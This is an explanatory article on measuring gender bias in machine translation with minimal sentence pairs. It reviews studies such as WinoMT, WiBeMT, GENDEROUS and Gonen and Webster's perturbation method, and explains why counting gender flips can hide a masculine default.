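# Testing machine translation with minimal pairs: how changing one word shows which gender a system prefers

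## Why a translation system must choose a gender, and what a minimal pair shows

French and Spanish make a speaker state a person's gender more often than English does, so a machine translation system working from English into either language often has to supply a gender that the English left out. Researchers who study gender bias in translation want to know which gender the system supplies, and one of their basic tools is the minimal pair, two sentences that are identical except for one word.

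Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, give a pair that they found by an automatic search of a Reddit careers forum. One sentence reads "so is that going to affect my chances of becoming a counselor?" The other has "nurse" in place of "counselor". Google Translate used the masculine *conseiller* for "counselor" and the feminine *infirmière* for "nurse", and the rest of the French was the same. The English doesn't show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and French also has the feminine *conseillère* and the masculine *infirmier*, so the system could have chosen the other gender in both sentences.

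### How languages mark gender

English marks gender mostly on pronouns such as *he* and *she*, and on a few nouns such as *mother* and *actress*. Most English role nouns (words for a person's occupation or role, such as *doctor*, *nurse* or *manager*) have the same form for all genders.

In French, Italian, German and Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, or, in German, neuter. For things, the class is arbitrary, so the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French. For people, it usually follows the person's gender, and the words around the noun have to agree with it. Gonen and Webster's example is "the tall teacher", which in Spanish is either *la maestra alta* or *el maestro alto*. All three words mark the gender, so removing it from one would still leave it visible in the other two. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (2023) gives an Italian example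 in the plural, "the children are happy", which becomes *i bambini sono contenti* or *le bambine sono contente*, with the article, noun and adjective all changing.

Hungarian, by contrast, uses one pronoun, *ő*, for he, she and it. In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Siewierska counted 254 languages out of 378 that, like Hungarian, make no gender distinction in their independent personal pronouns.

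*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) compares types of language using one sentence, "she/he is a good friend". Turkish uses *o iyi bir arkadaş* for both genders. English has two versions that differ in one word. Spanish has *Ella es una buena amiga* and *Él es un buen amigo*, which differ in four words out of five. A translator going from Spanish to Turkish drops the gender. A translator going from Turkish to Spanish, or from English to Spanish when the English sentence has no gendered pronoun, must find the gender elsewhere or make it up.

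Human translators face this problem too. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*. Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five grammatical gender languages had to choose a gender themselves, and did not all choose the same one.

### Ambiguous sources and gender cues

The cook example has an ambiguous source, meaning that the input gives no information about the gender of the person mentioned. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, give a shorter example, "The professor helped the kid." In Spanish the professor can be *profesor* or *profesora* and the kid *niño* or *niña*, so there are four correct translations, and more counting newer gender-neutral forms such as *profesore*. A careful translator can sometimes word the sentence to avoid specifying gender, but the same review found that even strong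 online systems almost never produce gender-inclusive translations. Google Translate and DeepL offer both a masculine and a feminine version of some simple sentences, but only one version of most text.

Since no version is wrong, translating "professor" as masculine once proves very little. But if the professor comes out masculine in 95 sentences out of 100, the tendency must come from the system, because the English contains nothing about gender. Researchers use "preference" to mean a regular tendency like this in the output where the input leaves the choice open. The word does not imply that the system has wishes or opinions.

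A translation can get a person's gender wrong when the source contains a gender cue, a word that settles that gender. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, use the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Here *her* refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation with a masculine doctor is wrong. Their test suite, WinoMT, is a large, fixed set of such sentences with a scoring procedure, and it has become the usual material for this kind of test. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, gave one of its sentences to ChatGPT in March 2025. In the sentence, a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". The Italian translation had *la governante*, a female housekeeper. This is an error and not just a preference, because *he* refers to the housekeeper.

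Calling the translation an error assumes that *he* in the soup sentence refers to the housekeeper. Most people will read it that way, but *he* could also be the cook. Savoldi and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that WinoMT's sentences are open to more than one reading.

A system that makes few gender errors can still strongly prefer one gender. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), the model that followed cues best, TowerPlus, also had the strongest tilt towards masculine forms when there was no cue. A test of how well a system follows cues is therefore a poor guide to its preference when there are none, and vice versa.

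### How a system arrives at a form

Most machine translation systems today use one of two designs. In an encoder-decoder model, one part of the network (the encoder) converts the source sentence into numbers, and another part (the decoder) writes the translation from them piece by piece. Developers train these models on huge collections of sentences paired with their translations. Large language models such as ChatGPT have only a decoder. They learn to continue text, mostly in one language at a time, and they translate when instructed to. For example, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, used the request "Translate the following text from English into Italian." Some recent systems add steps. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, have a language model write a pool of candidate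 translations and then have language models vote on them two at a time. A gender preference could enter at either step.

In either design the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the source and what it has written so far. In Italian the article often comes before the noun, so the choice of *il* or *la* may settle the gender before the model writes the profession. The probabilities come from the training text, which represents men and women unequally. Savoldi and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that women utter only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used for training. They also cite a search of English text by Romaine, who found 155 cases of "female doctor", "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" against 14 of "male doctor". Writers specify a doctor's gender more often when the doctor is a woman, so a plain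 "doctor" is more likely to refer to a man.

A system's output can be more skewed towards one gender than the text it was trained on. If a model gives the masculine form a probability of 70% and the feminine form 30%, and always writes the likelier form, it writes the masculine every time. The 2021 survey cites work by Roberts and colleagues that showed a similar effect in beam search, a common procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring partial translations at each step. Beam search favours the more frequent, masculine pronouns, whereas drawing at random according to the model's probabilities does not. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) also gives frequency as part of the reason why every system it tested leaned masculine when translating neutral job titles out of Basque.

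### What a minimal pair is

Minimal pairs come from the study of speech sounds. *Pat* and *bat* differ in one sound and mean different things, so the difference between *p* and *b* must matter in English. Linguists later applied the same reasoning to whole sentences, and researchers applied it to language models. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, and the test checks whether a model gives the acceptable one the higher probability. A typical pair is "The teacher who met the students *is* smart" and the same sentence with *are*. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) uses this example to explain that nothing else can interfere with the comparison because only one feature differs.

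Translation allows two versions of the test. In a source-side pair, as in the counselor and nurse example, the system translates two input sentences and the tester compares the translations. In a target-side pair, a model scores two ready-made translations of one input to show which it favours.

The two sentences in a source-side pair differ by one word, and the same system translates each separately with the same settings. If the gender of the translated role noun differs between the two outputs (a flip), the changed word is the only thing in the input that could have caused it. If Gonen and Webster had instead compared a nurse on a hospital ward with a mechanic in a garage, the ward or the garage could have caused the difference.

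The argument assumes that the system translates the same sentence the same way every time. Language models that choose at random among likely words do not always do so, and a tester using them should translate each sentence several times before attributing a difference to the changed word. Even then, a change in gender shows only that the word made the difference, not which of its properties did. The cause may be grammatical, since some nouns have a fixed gender whoever they refer to. The French *victime*, for example, is feminine even when the victim is a man.

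The changed word can also be the gender cue itself. Manna and colleagues (2025) took a sentence about an analyst who consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books" and swapped *she* for *he*. The correct Italian changes from *la bibliotecaria* to *il bibliotecario*, and all three systems they tested got both right. With the counselor and the nurse, a change of gender shows which gender the system prefers, but here the gender should change. If it doesn't, the pronoun had no effect on the noun. Their measure, Minimal Pair Accuracy, counts the pairs in which a system gets both sentences right.

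### The masculine default and the stereotype effect

Two tendencies can determine which gender a system gives an ambiguous role noun. The masculine default is a tendency to use masculine forms whatever the role. For example, *employee* has no particular association with men, but in Gonen and Webster's random sample of pairs that did not flip, Google Translate made it masculine in French 406 times and never feminine. The stereotype effect is a tendency to choose the gender that people commonly associate with the role. Among the French pairs that did flip, *nurse* was translated as feminine 36 times and never as masculine. These counts come from differently selected groups, so they illustrate the tendencies but don't measure how common they are.

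Many examples fit both a masculine default and a gender stereotype. Either would explain a masculine *doctor*. Either would also explain why ChatGPT, in a September 2025 test by Manna and colleagues, translated a farmer as *il contadino* even though the English sentence used *she*. A role associated with women, such as nurse, can distinguish the two explanations. If the nurse comes out feminine, the association has overridden the default, but if she comes out masculine like everyone else, the default has overridden the association.

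This also explains why counting flips can miss a gender preference. If a tester puts *manager* and then *employee* into the same sentence, both will very probably come out masculine. A tester who looks only for flips records nothing, although the system has chosen the masculine both times.

### An early test: Google Translate in 2018

One of the first large tests, now of historical interest, shows both tendencies. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) took 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and put them into a fixed sentence meaning "he or she is a …" in twelve languages that need not mark gender there, including Hungarian. The Hungarian sentence is *ő egy …*, and any two sentences built on it make a minimal pair. In April 2018 they used Google Translate to translate all the sentences into English.

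The English translations had a male pronoun 58.9% of the time, a female one 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%. No pronoun could be extracted from the rest. The preference for male pronouns varied with the job, as a stereotype effect would predict. In architecture and engineering, 72.7% of translations had a male pronoun and 2.3% a female one, while in healthcare support the figures were 43.8% and 25%. Women hold 87.1% of American jobs in healthcare support, so male pronouns were heavily overrepresented even there. Across all occupations, the average share of women was 35.9%, about three times the share of female pronouns. American job figures are an odd benchmark for sentences in Hungarian or Swahili, but they do show that the system was not merely mirroring the US labour market.

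The study by Prates and colleagues has a flaw in its worked example, *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google Translate rendered as "she's a nurse". *Ápolónő* ends in *nő*, the Hungarian word for woman, so "she" is correct and reveals no preference. Even when a template keeps the rest of the sentence the same, someone has to check whether the inserted word already specifies gender.

In December 2018 Google began to show feminine and masculine translations side by side for some inputs, and said that its system had been reproducing biases in the translated text it learned from. Such biases were still present in February 2025, when Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja*, in which *hän* can refer to a person of any gender. Both systems returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

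## Choosing which word to change

Before translating anything, a tester has to decide which word to change and whether the translation's gender should change as a result. A change of gender counts against the system in the Hungarian test by Prates and colleagues, where only the job title changes, but in its favour in the librarian test by Manna and colleagues, where *she* becomes *he*.

Researchers mostly choose among four designs.

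| What changes | Example | What an unbiased system does | What a departure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role noun, in an ambiguous source | "The *doctor/nurse* finished the work." | Gives both nouns the same gender, and over many sentences uses masculine and feminine forms about equally | A flip points to a stereotype effect. Masculine forms for every noun point to a masculine default. |
| The gender cue | "The cook made soup for the housekeeper because *she/he* helped clean the room." | Makes the housekeeper feminine with *she* and masculine with *he* | Without a flip, one of the two translations is wrong, and the pronoun had no effect on the noun. |
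| An adjective or verb | "The *shy/clever* assistant finished the work." | Gives the assistant the same gender in both | A flip shows that a word with no bearing on gender changed it. |
| The gender cue, with *they* as a neutral control | "The assistant finished *her/their* work." | Makes the assistant feminine with *her*, and with *their* leaves the gender open or uses both genders about equally | If one gender dominates with *their*, the system prefers it when there is no cue. |

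### Checking a relation when there is no correct answer

When nobody can list a program's correct outputs in advance, software engineers can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but does know that it equals the sine of 143 degrees. If the program returns different numbers for the two, at least one is wrong. This method suits translation because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, sort the existing tests by whether the two translations should match or differ.

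In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) expect that changing one word should not change the grammatical structure of the translation. Their program for structure-invariant testing (SIT) replaces a noun or adjective with another that a language model predicts for the same position, and flags pairs whose translations differ too much in structure. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did so again when *cute* replaced *smart*. When *tall* replaced it, the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall." From 200 sentences, SIT found 64 faulty cases in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator. About 70% of its top-ranked reports contained a real error.

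*Improving Machine Translation Systems via Isotopic Replacement* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents CAT, which compares the wording of translations, whereas SIT compares their structure. CAT replaces a word with one that has a similar meaning in that context, so the rest of the translation should change little. It then approximately removes the translations of the two words and checks whether the remaining text is similar. According to the abstract, CAT detects 129% more translation bugs than TransRepair, an earlier program by most of the same researchers.

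One of the examples for TransRepair is a gender test. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that in July 2019 Google Translate rendered "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese with a phrase meaning "very good" research. With *women* in place of *men*, the Chinese meant "a lot of" research. Both subjects had the right gender. The error was in the translation of *good*, which was the same in both English sentences, so a tester who checks only the gender of the role noun would miss it.

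PatInv reverses the expected relation, because the two translations should differ. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues change or remove a word so that the meaning changes, and flag the pair if the translation stays exactly the same. In a sentence about the southern border, they replaced "meltdown" with "development". Google Translate gave the same Hindi for both sentences, and it was wrong for both because it referred to a "nearby system". Using 200 English sentences translated into Hindi and Chinese, PatInv found 308 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 223 in Bing.

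When a gender test swaps a role noun or an adjective, the two translations should keep the same gender, so the test needs a check like SIT's or CAT's. Swapping *she* for *he* should change the gender, which requires a check like PatInv's.

Neither relation guarantees a good translation. A system that makes everybody masculine passes every test of matching. Tests of difference can also miss errors, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *SemMT*. Google Translate turned a sentence about households "not containing only young people" into Chinese about households that do contain only young people. When the researchers removed *not* from the English, the Chinese changed too, so the pair passed although the first translation reversed the meaning. A pair can also pass wrongly when a tester swaps *she* for *he* and compares whole sentences, because the translated pronoun may change while the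 noun stays masculine in both. The tester therefore has to compare the gender of the noun itself.

Checking only gender also removes a common source of false alarms. Xie and colleagues attribute 72.5% of CAT's false alarms on English to Chinese with Google Translate to synonyms, which CAT wrongly flags as changes in meaning. Synonyms don't affect a test that records only *masculine* or *feminine*, unless one of them is a fixed-gender noun.

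### Changing the role noun

In August 2020 Google Translate turned the Hungarian *ő egy orvos* into "he is a doctor" and *ő egy bébiszitter* into "she is a babysitter". Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, repeated the test by Prates and colleagues for this one language pair, with 742 occupations. They left out Hungarian job titles that reveal gender, such as *színésznő* (actress), because the earlier study's nurse example had used one. They also noticed that starting the sentence with a capital letter, or dropping the optional article *egy*, could change the English pronoun. A tester who varies the noun therefore has to keep everything else the same, including capitalization, and a result from one template may not hold for another.

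The noun also needs both a masculine and a feminine form in the target language. Stanovsky and colleagues give French *soldat* (soldier) and Spanish *sastre* (tailor) as examples of nouns without a feminine form. Because *soldat* has only a masculine form, a system's use of it doesn't show which gender the system prefers.

It is harder to decide what an unbiased system would do with a good noun. One answer, which Farkas and Németh credit to Cho and colleagues, is to use *he* and *she* equally often. Farkas and Németh reject it because men and women are not equally common in most jobs. They compare Google Translate with an "optimal" translator, one that always uses the pronoun of the majority in each job. Suppose that 60% of the people in a job are women. A system that always writes *she* misdescribes the other 40%, and no system that gives a single answer can do better, so the optimal error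 is 40. A system that always writes *he* has an error of 60. Their bias score is

B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

where E_t is the error of the tested system and E_o the optimal error. Here it is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. Statisticians in Hungary are 73% women, and Google Translate wrote *he*, which gives (73 − 27) / 27, or about 1.7.

By this standard, a flip between *carpenter* and *nurse* is not a fault, because it follows the workforce. The standard also gives a perfect score to a system that writes *she* every time for a job in which 40% of workers are men. That seems too generous, because a sentence is about one person, and the make-up of an occupation is weak evidence about that person's gender. The equal split is the better default for a minimal-pair test, and the table above uses it.

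In April 2020, Google Translate's pronouns were a poor match for both the Hungarian census and people's perceptions of occupations. It wrote *he* for 79% of the occupations. It wrote *he* for 67% of the jobs in which the census shows a majority of women, and *she* for only 14% of those with a majority of men. Farkas and Németh also asked a sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults to rate 100 occupations as masculine or feminine. The translations didn't match these ratings for 20 occupations, 17 of which people saw as feminine. The mismatch with the census was larger, at 30%, so Google Translate's choices were closer to how people see a job than to who actually does it.

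### Changing the gender cue: WinoMT

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT by combining two English datasets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias. Both were designed to test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people, usually by role, and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. Readers agree on which one about 95% of the time.

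Winogender contributes 720 sentences, divided equally among masculine, feminine and neutral pronouns. WinoBias contributes 3,168, which cover 40 occupations and use no neutral pronouns. The total is 3,888, of which 240 are neutral and the rest are split almost evenly between masculine and feminine. Each WinoBias sentence has a pro-stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version, giving two subsets of 1,584. US labour statistics determine which gender counts as the stereotype for a job.

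Troles and Schmid (2021), in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, quote an anti-stereotypical example: "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." The pro-stereotypical version has *he* instead of *she*. DeepL translated the version with *she* into German with *den Entwickler*, a male developer. The German still has *sie* (she), but the only feminine noun it can now refer to is *die Reinigungskraft*, the cleaner, so a German reader would think that the cleaner, not the developer, leaves the room dirty.

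Stanovsky and colleagues translated WinoMT from English into Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. They used four commercial systems (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN), plus one academic model each for French and German. A program then found the translated role noun and identified its gender. On a sample of the translations, native speakers agreed with the program 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

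The results are now of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later work. Google Translate's gender accuracy was 63.6% in French, 53.1% in Spanish and 37.7% in Russian. The best result for any system and language was 74.1%, for Microsoft Translator in German. A system that made every role noun masculine would score about 47%, because it would get the men right. Some scores are below that, perhaps partly because the gender of a translated noun is not always visible. The Italian article *l'*, for example, is used for both genders.

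Stanovsky and colleagues also compared groups of sentences using the F1 score, which falls both when a system misses a form and when it uses the form wrongly. Every system did better on men than on women in every language, except Microsoft Translator in German, which did equally well on both. Every system in every language did better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, by margins from 5.3 points (SYSTRAN in Arabic) to 47.3 points (Amazon Translate in Hebrew). The gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences is stronger evidence of a stereotype effect than the gap between men and women, because a masculine default would also favour men but could not by itself make a female nurse easier to translate than a female developer.

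WinoBias consists of he/she pairs, but Stanovsky and colleagues scored each sentence separately. A system whose choice of gender doesn't depend on the pronoun still gets one sentence in each pair right, so it scores about 50%. Minimal Pair Accuracy therefore requires both sentences to be right.

### Changing an adjective or a verb

Stanovsky and colleagues also added *pretty* before nouns referring to women and *handsome* before nouns referring to men, as in "The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her". Google Translate's gender accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. They took this to mean that *pretty* makes a system more likely to translate a noun as feminine. But they used *pretty* only for women and *handsome* only for men, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the adjectives' gender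 associations or from adding an adjective at all.

Troles and Schmid separated the two with WiBeMT, a much larger extension of WinoBias for English to German. They scored thousands of adjectives and verbs by how close each lies to words like *she*, *he*, *mother* and *uncle* in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. They picked ten feminine adjectives, such as *sassy* and *blonde*, and ten masculine ones, such as *jovial* and *eminent*, from the two ends of the ranking. Adding each adjective to each WinoBias sentence gave 63,360 sentences, all with a pronoun that settles the gender. They also combined 42 verbs with 99 occupations to write 4,158 sentences without a pronoun, such as "The X dances in the club" and "The X boasts about the new car", where X is the occupation. With the 3,168 original sentences, the total is 70,686.

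They translated everything with DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate in July 2020. The table gives the percentage of gendered translations in which the role noun was feminine.

| System | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective | Masculine verb, no pronoun | Feminine verb, no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7 | 44.6 | 49.5 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.8 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
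| Google Translate | 33.2 | 37.9 | 40.1 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

About half the sentences with a pronoun are about women, so a perfect system would score about 50 in the first three columns. Feminine adjectives raised the share of feminine nouns by about seven points, and masculine adjectives raised it too, which surprised Troles and Schmid. Adding any adjective raised the share of correct genders by 12 to 13 points in sentences with *she* and lowered it by one to five points in sentences with *he*. They conclude that Stanovsky and colleagues could have used either *pretty* or *handsome* for everyone and still seen higher accuracy.

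The percentages for masculine adjectives need some care because they leave out translations that Troles and Schmid classed as wrong or inconclusive. These made up about 19% of Microsoft's output and 14% of Google's with masculine adjectives, compared with under 6% for each without an adjective. The result doesn't depend on these exclusions, however, since fewer than 3% of DeepL's translations were excluded and it shows the same rise.

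Troles and Schmid report that adjectives influence gender more than verbs do. Most of that difference comes from the effect of having any adjective at all. Comparing feminine with masculine words isolates the effect of a word's gender association. In that comparison, the gap is 4.9 points with adjectives and 5.3 with verbs for DeepL, 3.2 and 2.3 for Microsoft, and 2.2 and 0.6 for Google. The verb sentences are also not strict minimal pairs, since "dancing in the club" and "boasting about the new car" differ in more than the verb.

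Farkas and Németh instead concluded that the occupation matters more than the adjective. When they added *good*, *very good*, *bad* or *very bad* to their Hungarian sentences, the English pronoun changed for only 5% to 12% of occupations, nearly always from *she* to *he*. With *very bad*, the share of *she* fell from 21% to 9%.

The Hungarian sentences used *good* and *bad*, which are not obviously masculine or feminine, while Troles and Schmid chose adjectives for WiBeMT that are. The Hungarian sentences also contained no gender cue, so the occupation was the main thing that could influence the pronoun's gender. In WiBeMT, the adjectives appeared only in sentences with a cue, and much of their effect was to make the noun agree with *she* more often. Occupation also dominated in WiBeMT's verb sentences, which had no pronoun. Jobs with a masculine or neutral association were translated as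 feminine less than 2% of the time, even with a feminine verb, compared with 17.6% to 25.1% of the time, depending on the system, for jobs with a feminine association.

Neither study explains why extra adjectives made *he* more likely in one case and feminine nouns more likely in the other. Farkas and Németh suggest that more complex sentences make a male pronoun more likely, but the WiBeMT results don't fit that explanation.

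Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) later tested adjectives in ambiguous sentences directly in *GENDEROUS*. They wrote 30 short sentences such as "The assistant finished the work." Ten use occupations dominated by women, ten use occupations dominated by men, and ten use occupations with a more even mix. They then added each of 15 adjectives to every sentence, which made 450 more. Five of the adjectives have feminine associations, five have masculine associations and five are neutral. In February and March 2025 they translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with DeepL, Google Translate and two language models, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, and labelled the gender of every translation by hand.

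In Greek, German and Spanish, between 66% and 77% of translations were masculine, depending on the system. GPT-4o had the highest share and EuroLLM the lowest, though partly because EuroLLM made more errors of other kinds. Male-dominated and mixed occupations were translated as masculine 87% to 93% of the time, whatever the adjective. The adjective made a difference only for female-dominated occupations, where *pleasant* and *shy* made a masculine translation less likely than no adjective did. Hackenbuchner and colleagues contrast this with the strong effect of adjectives in WiBeMT, but it agrees well with the results for WiBeMT sentences that have no pronoun. When a sentence contains no cue, the gender depends largely on the noun, and an adjective can change it only for nouns that are not already translated as masculine nearly every time.

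In the same data, *stable* was one of the masculine adjectives, but the Greek translation of "the stable nutritionist" described a nutritionist who belonged to a horse stable. The comparison is fair only if the new word keeps the sense the tester intended.

### Replacing the cue with *they*

When a source has *he* and the doctor is translated as masculine, the tester can't tell whether the pronoun had any effect, because the doctor might have been masculine anyway. A version with *they* gives a baseline. If the doctor is masculine with *they* and *he* but feminine with *she*, the system has a masculine default and *she* overrode it. If the doctor is masculine all three times, the pronoun had no effect. The 240 neutral sentences in WinoMT allow this comparison. Prior Bias, a measure of the split between masculine and feminine forms, likewise uses sources without a gender cue.

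The control works only if the system translates *they* properly, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues found that the systems usually didn't. The researchers rewrote their 30 base sentences with *their*, as in "The assistant finished their work." The two versions differ in one word and neither reveals the assistant's gender, so the noun should be translated the same way in both. In Greek, German and Spanish, almost none of the translations of the sentences with *their* were neutral, and between 50% and 87% were masculine. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes treated *their* as plural. "The firefighter finished their work" became a sentence about several firefighters in German and Spanish, which spoils the comparison because the test measures the gender given to one person.

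The word *their* can alter the result, most clearly in Dutch. Most Dutch job titles serve for any gender, and 60% to 75% of the translations without *their* were neutral. With *their*, 70% of DeepL's translations and 73% of Google Translate's were masculine, typically because *their work* became *zijn werk* (his work), while 70% of GPT-4o's were still neutral. "The work" is therefore a safer baseline than "their work" where the sentence allows it.

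## Finding sentence pairs in real text

WinoMT consists of sentences that its makers built from templates, such as "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." Few people would write such a sentence except to test a computer, so a tester who wants to know how a system translates ordinary English needs sentences that people wrote for other reasons. Gonen and Webster took theirs from a Reddit careers forum. Their program turns each suitable sentence into ten minimal pairs and picks out the pairs in which Google Translate gives the person a different gender in each translation.

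### From one sentence to a flagged pair

Gonen and Webster explain their method with an invented sentence, "A doctor works in a hospital", and its Spanish translation.

1. The program keeps the sentence only if it mentions exactly one person and leaves that person's gender open. A named-entity recogniser, a tool that labels words by type, marks the words that refer to people. The program drops sentences with more than one such word, and sentences in which the word is a name, a gendered noun such as *mother* or *nephew*, or not a noun at all. The doctor sentence passes.
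2. The program hides *doctor* and passes the rest to BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. BERT ranks the words that could fill the gap. From the first 100, the program accepts the first ten that name a person and that leave a sentence which still passes step 1. One of them is *nurse*.
3. Google Translate translates the original and each new sentence separately. The results here are *Un doctor trabaja en un hospital* and *Una enfermera trabaja en un hospital*.
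4. An alignment program matches the words of each translation with the English words. It finds that *doctor* corresponds to *doctor* and *nurse* to *enfermera*.
5. A grammatical analyser labels *doctor* masculine and *enfermera* feminine.
6. The genders differ, so the program flags the pair. If BERT had proposed *surgeon* and Google Translate had made the surgeon masculine too, the program would not have flagged it.

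The program can find nouns that nobody thought to test because it doesn't need a list of occupations. It does need a list of English words to exclude, such as *mother*.

That list can't catch a sentence whose meaning reveals the person's gender. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, give the example "The patient went into labour." It mentions one person and contains no gendered word, so it could pass the filter, but the patient is very likely a woman. If a system makes this patient feminine and a substituted *prisoner* masculine, it got the patient's gender right, and the change is weak evidence of its preferences.

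### From 29,330 sentences to 100 pairs

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Sentences from the careers forum | 29,330 |
| Sentences with one person of unstated gender | 4,016 |
| Pairs after BERT's substitutions | 40,160 |
| Pairs flagged because the genders differ | 592 to 1,012, depending on the target language |
| Flagged pairs that people confirmed | 100 each for French, German and Spanish, 59 for Russian |
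| Unflagged pairs added for comparison | 100 per language |

About one sentence in seven passed the filter. In the final human check, annotators accepted only between a tenth and a third of the flagged pairs, depending on the language, mostly because fixed-gender nouns such as *victime* had caused false alarms.

Gonen and Webster added the unflagged pairs because the flagged ones had been selected using Google Translate's output. Another system might change gender in different places, which a test suite made only of Google Translate's flips would miss. The selection also makes comparisons between systems unfair. The 2020 version of Google Translate flips on every confirmed pair, because a pair had to cause a flip to be included. Another system with equally strong preferences would almost certainly flip on fewer of them and look better.

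### What the pairs showed about Google Translate in 2020

The table gives masculine and feminine translations, in that order, for some of the most frequent nouns. The first three rows come from flagged pairs and the last two from unflagged ones.

| Noun | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (flagged) | 0 : 36 | 0 : 21 | 0 : 31 | 0 : 32 |
| secretary (flagged) | 0 : 17 | 0 : 27 | 0 : 26 | not among the top five |
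| teacher (flagged) | 7 : 1 | 3 : 7 | 4 : 29 | not among the top five |
| manager (unflagged) | 685 : 1 | 594 : 0 | 691 : 0 | 713 : 0 |
| employee (unflagged) | 406 : 0 | 320 : 0 | 446 : 0 | 392 : 0 |

Among the unflagged pairs, Google Translate produced one female manager in 2,684 across the four languages. Nurses and secretaries in the flagged pairs were always women.

The counts for *teacher* are harder to interpret because the flagged pairs contain too many feminine translations of the word. Every flagged pair has one feminine noun, and Google Translate made almost every other noun masculine. A feminine *teacher* therefore produced a flip when paired with nearly any other noun, while a masculine one produced a flip only when paired with *nurse* or *secretary*. Google Translate may have favored the feminine for *teacher* in Spanish and the masculine in French, as the counts suggest, but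 4 to 29 is not an estimate of how it translated the word into Spanish in general.

The same reasoning weakens the one finding that Gonen and Webster present as new. One forum post contained the words "probably not even as a seasoned nurse". BERT replaced *nurse* with *fighter*, and the pair flipped in all four languages. They credit their method with discovering the link between *fighter* and the masculine, since word lists based on occupations would not have included *fighter*. Those lists do miss the word, but *employee* was also masculine every time, so almost any replacement for *nurse* would have flipped the pair. To show that *fighter* is more strongly masculine than *employee*, a tester would have to put both into sentences that favour the feminine and check which one the system still translates as masculine.

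### Why the share of flagged pairs is not a rate of bias

The program flagged between 1.5% and 2.5% of the 40,160 pairs, but these percentages are a poor measure of how often Google Translate showed gender bias. Removing the false alarms would bring the figure below 1%. The larger problem, as with *manager* and *employee*, is that a system that makes everybody masculine never produces a flip.

Two invented systems show how misleading this can be. System A translates every person as masculine. System B picks masculine or feminine at random for each sentence, with equal probability. Each system translates 1,000 pairs (2,000 sentences).

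| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine translations | 2,000 | about 1,000 |
| Pairs with two masculine nouns | 1,000 | about 250 |
| Pairs with two feminine nouns | 0 | about 250 |
| Flagged pairs | 0 | about 500 |

The number of flagged pairs is misleading here, because System A has none despite having the strongest possible gender preference, while System B has many despite having no preference. System B's flips are random, which a tester could discover by checking whether the same nouns come out feminine each time.

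The two systems are extreme cases of a simple relation. Suppose that a system makes a share f of all nouns feminine, and that the two nouns in a pair are independent of each other. The pair flips if the first is feminine and the second masculine, or the other way round, so the expected share of flagged pairs is

2f(1 − f)

This is zero when f is 0, rises to one half when f is one half, and falls back to zero when f is 1. A low share of flagged pairs can therefore mean that the system almost never writes the feminine. Shares of 1.5% and 2.5% imply an f of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, or about one feminine noun in a hundred. The estimate is crude, because BERT's substitutes are not independent of the original noun and because fixed-gender nouns count as feminine too, but it fits the manager counts. In Google Translate's case, the low share of flips resulted from the masculine default.

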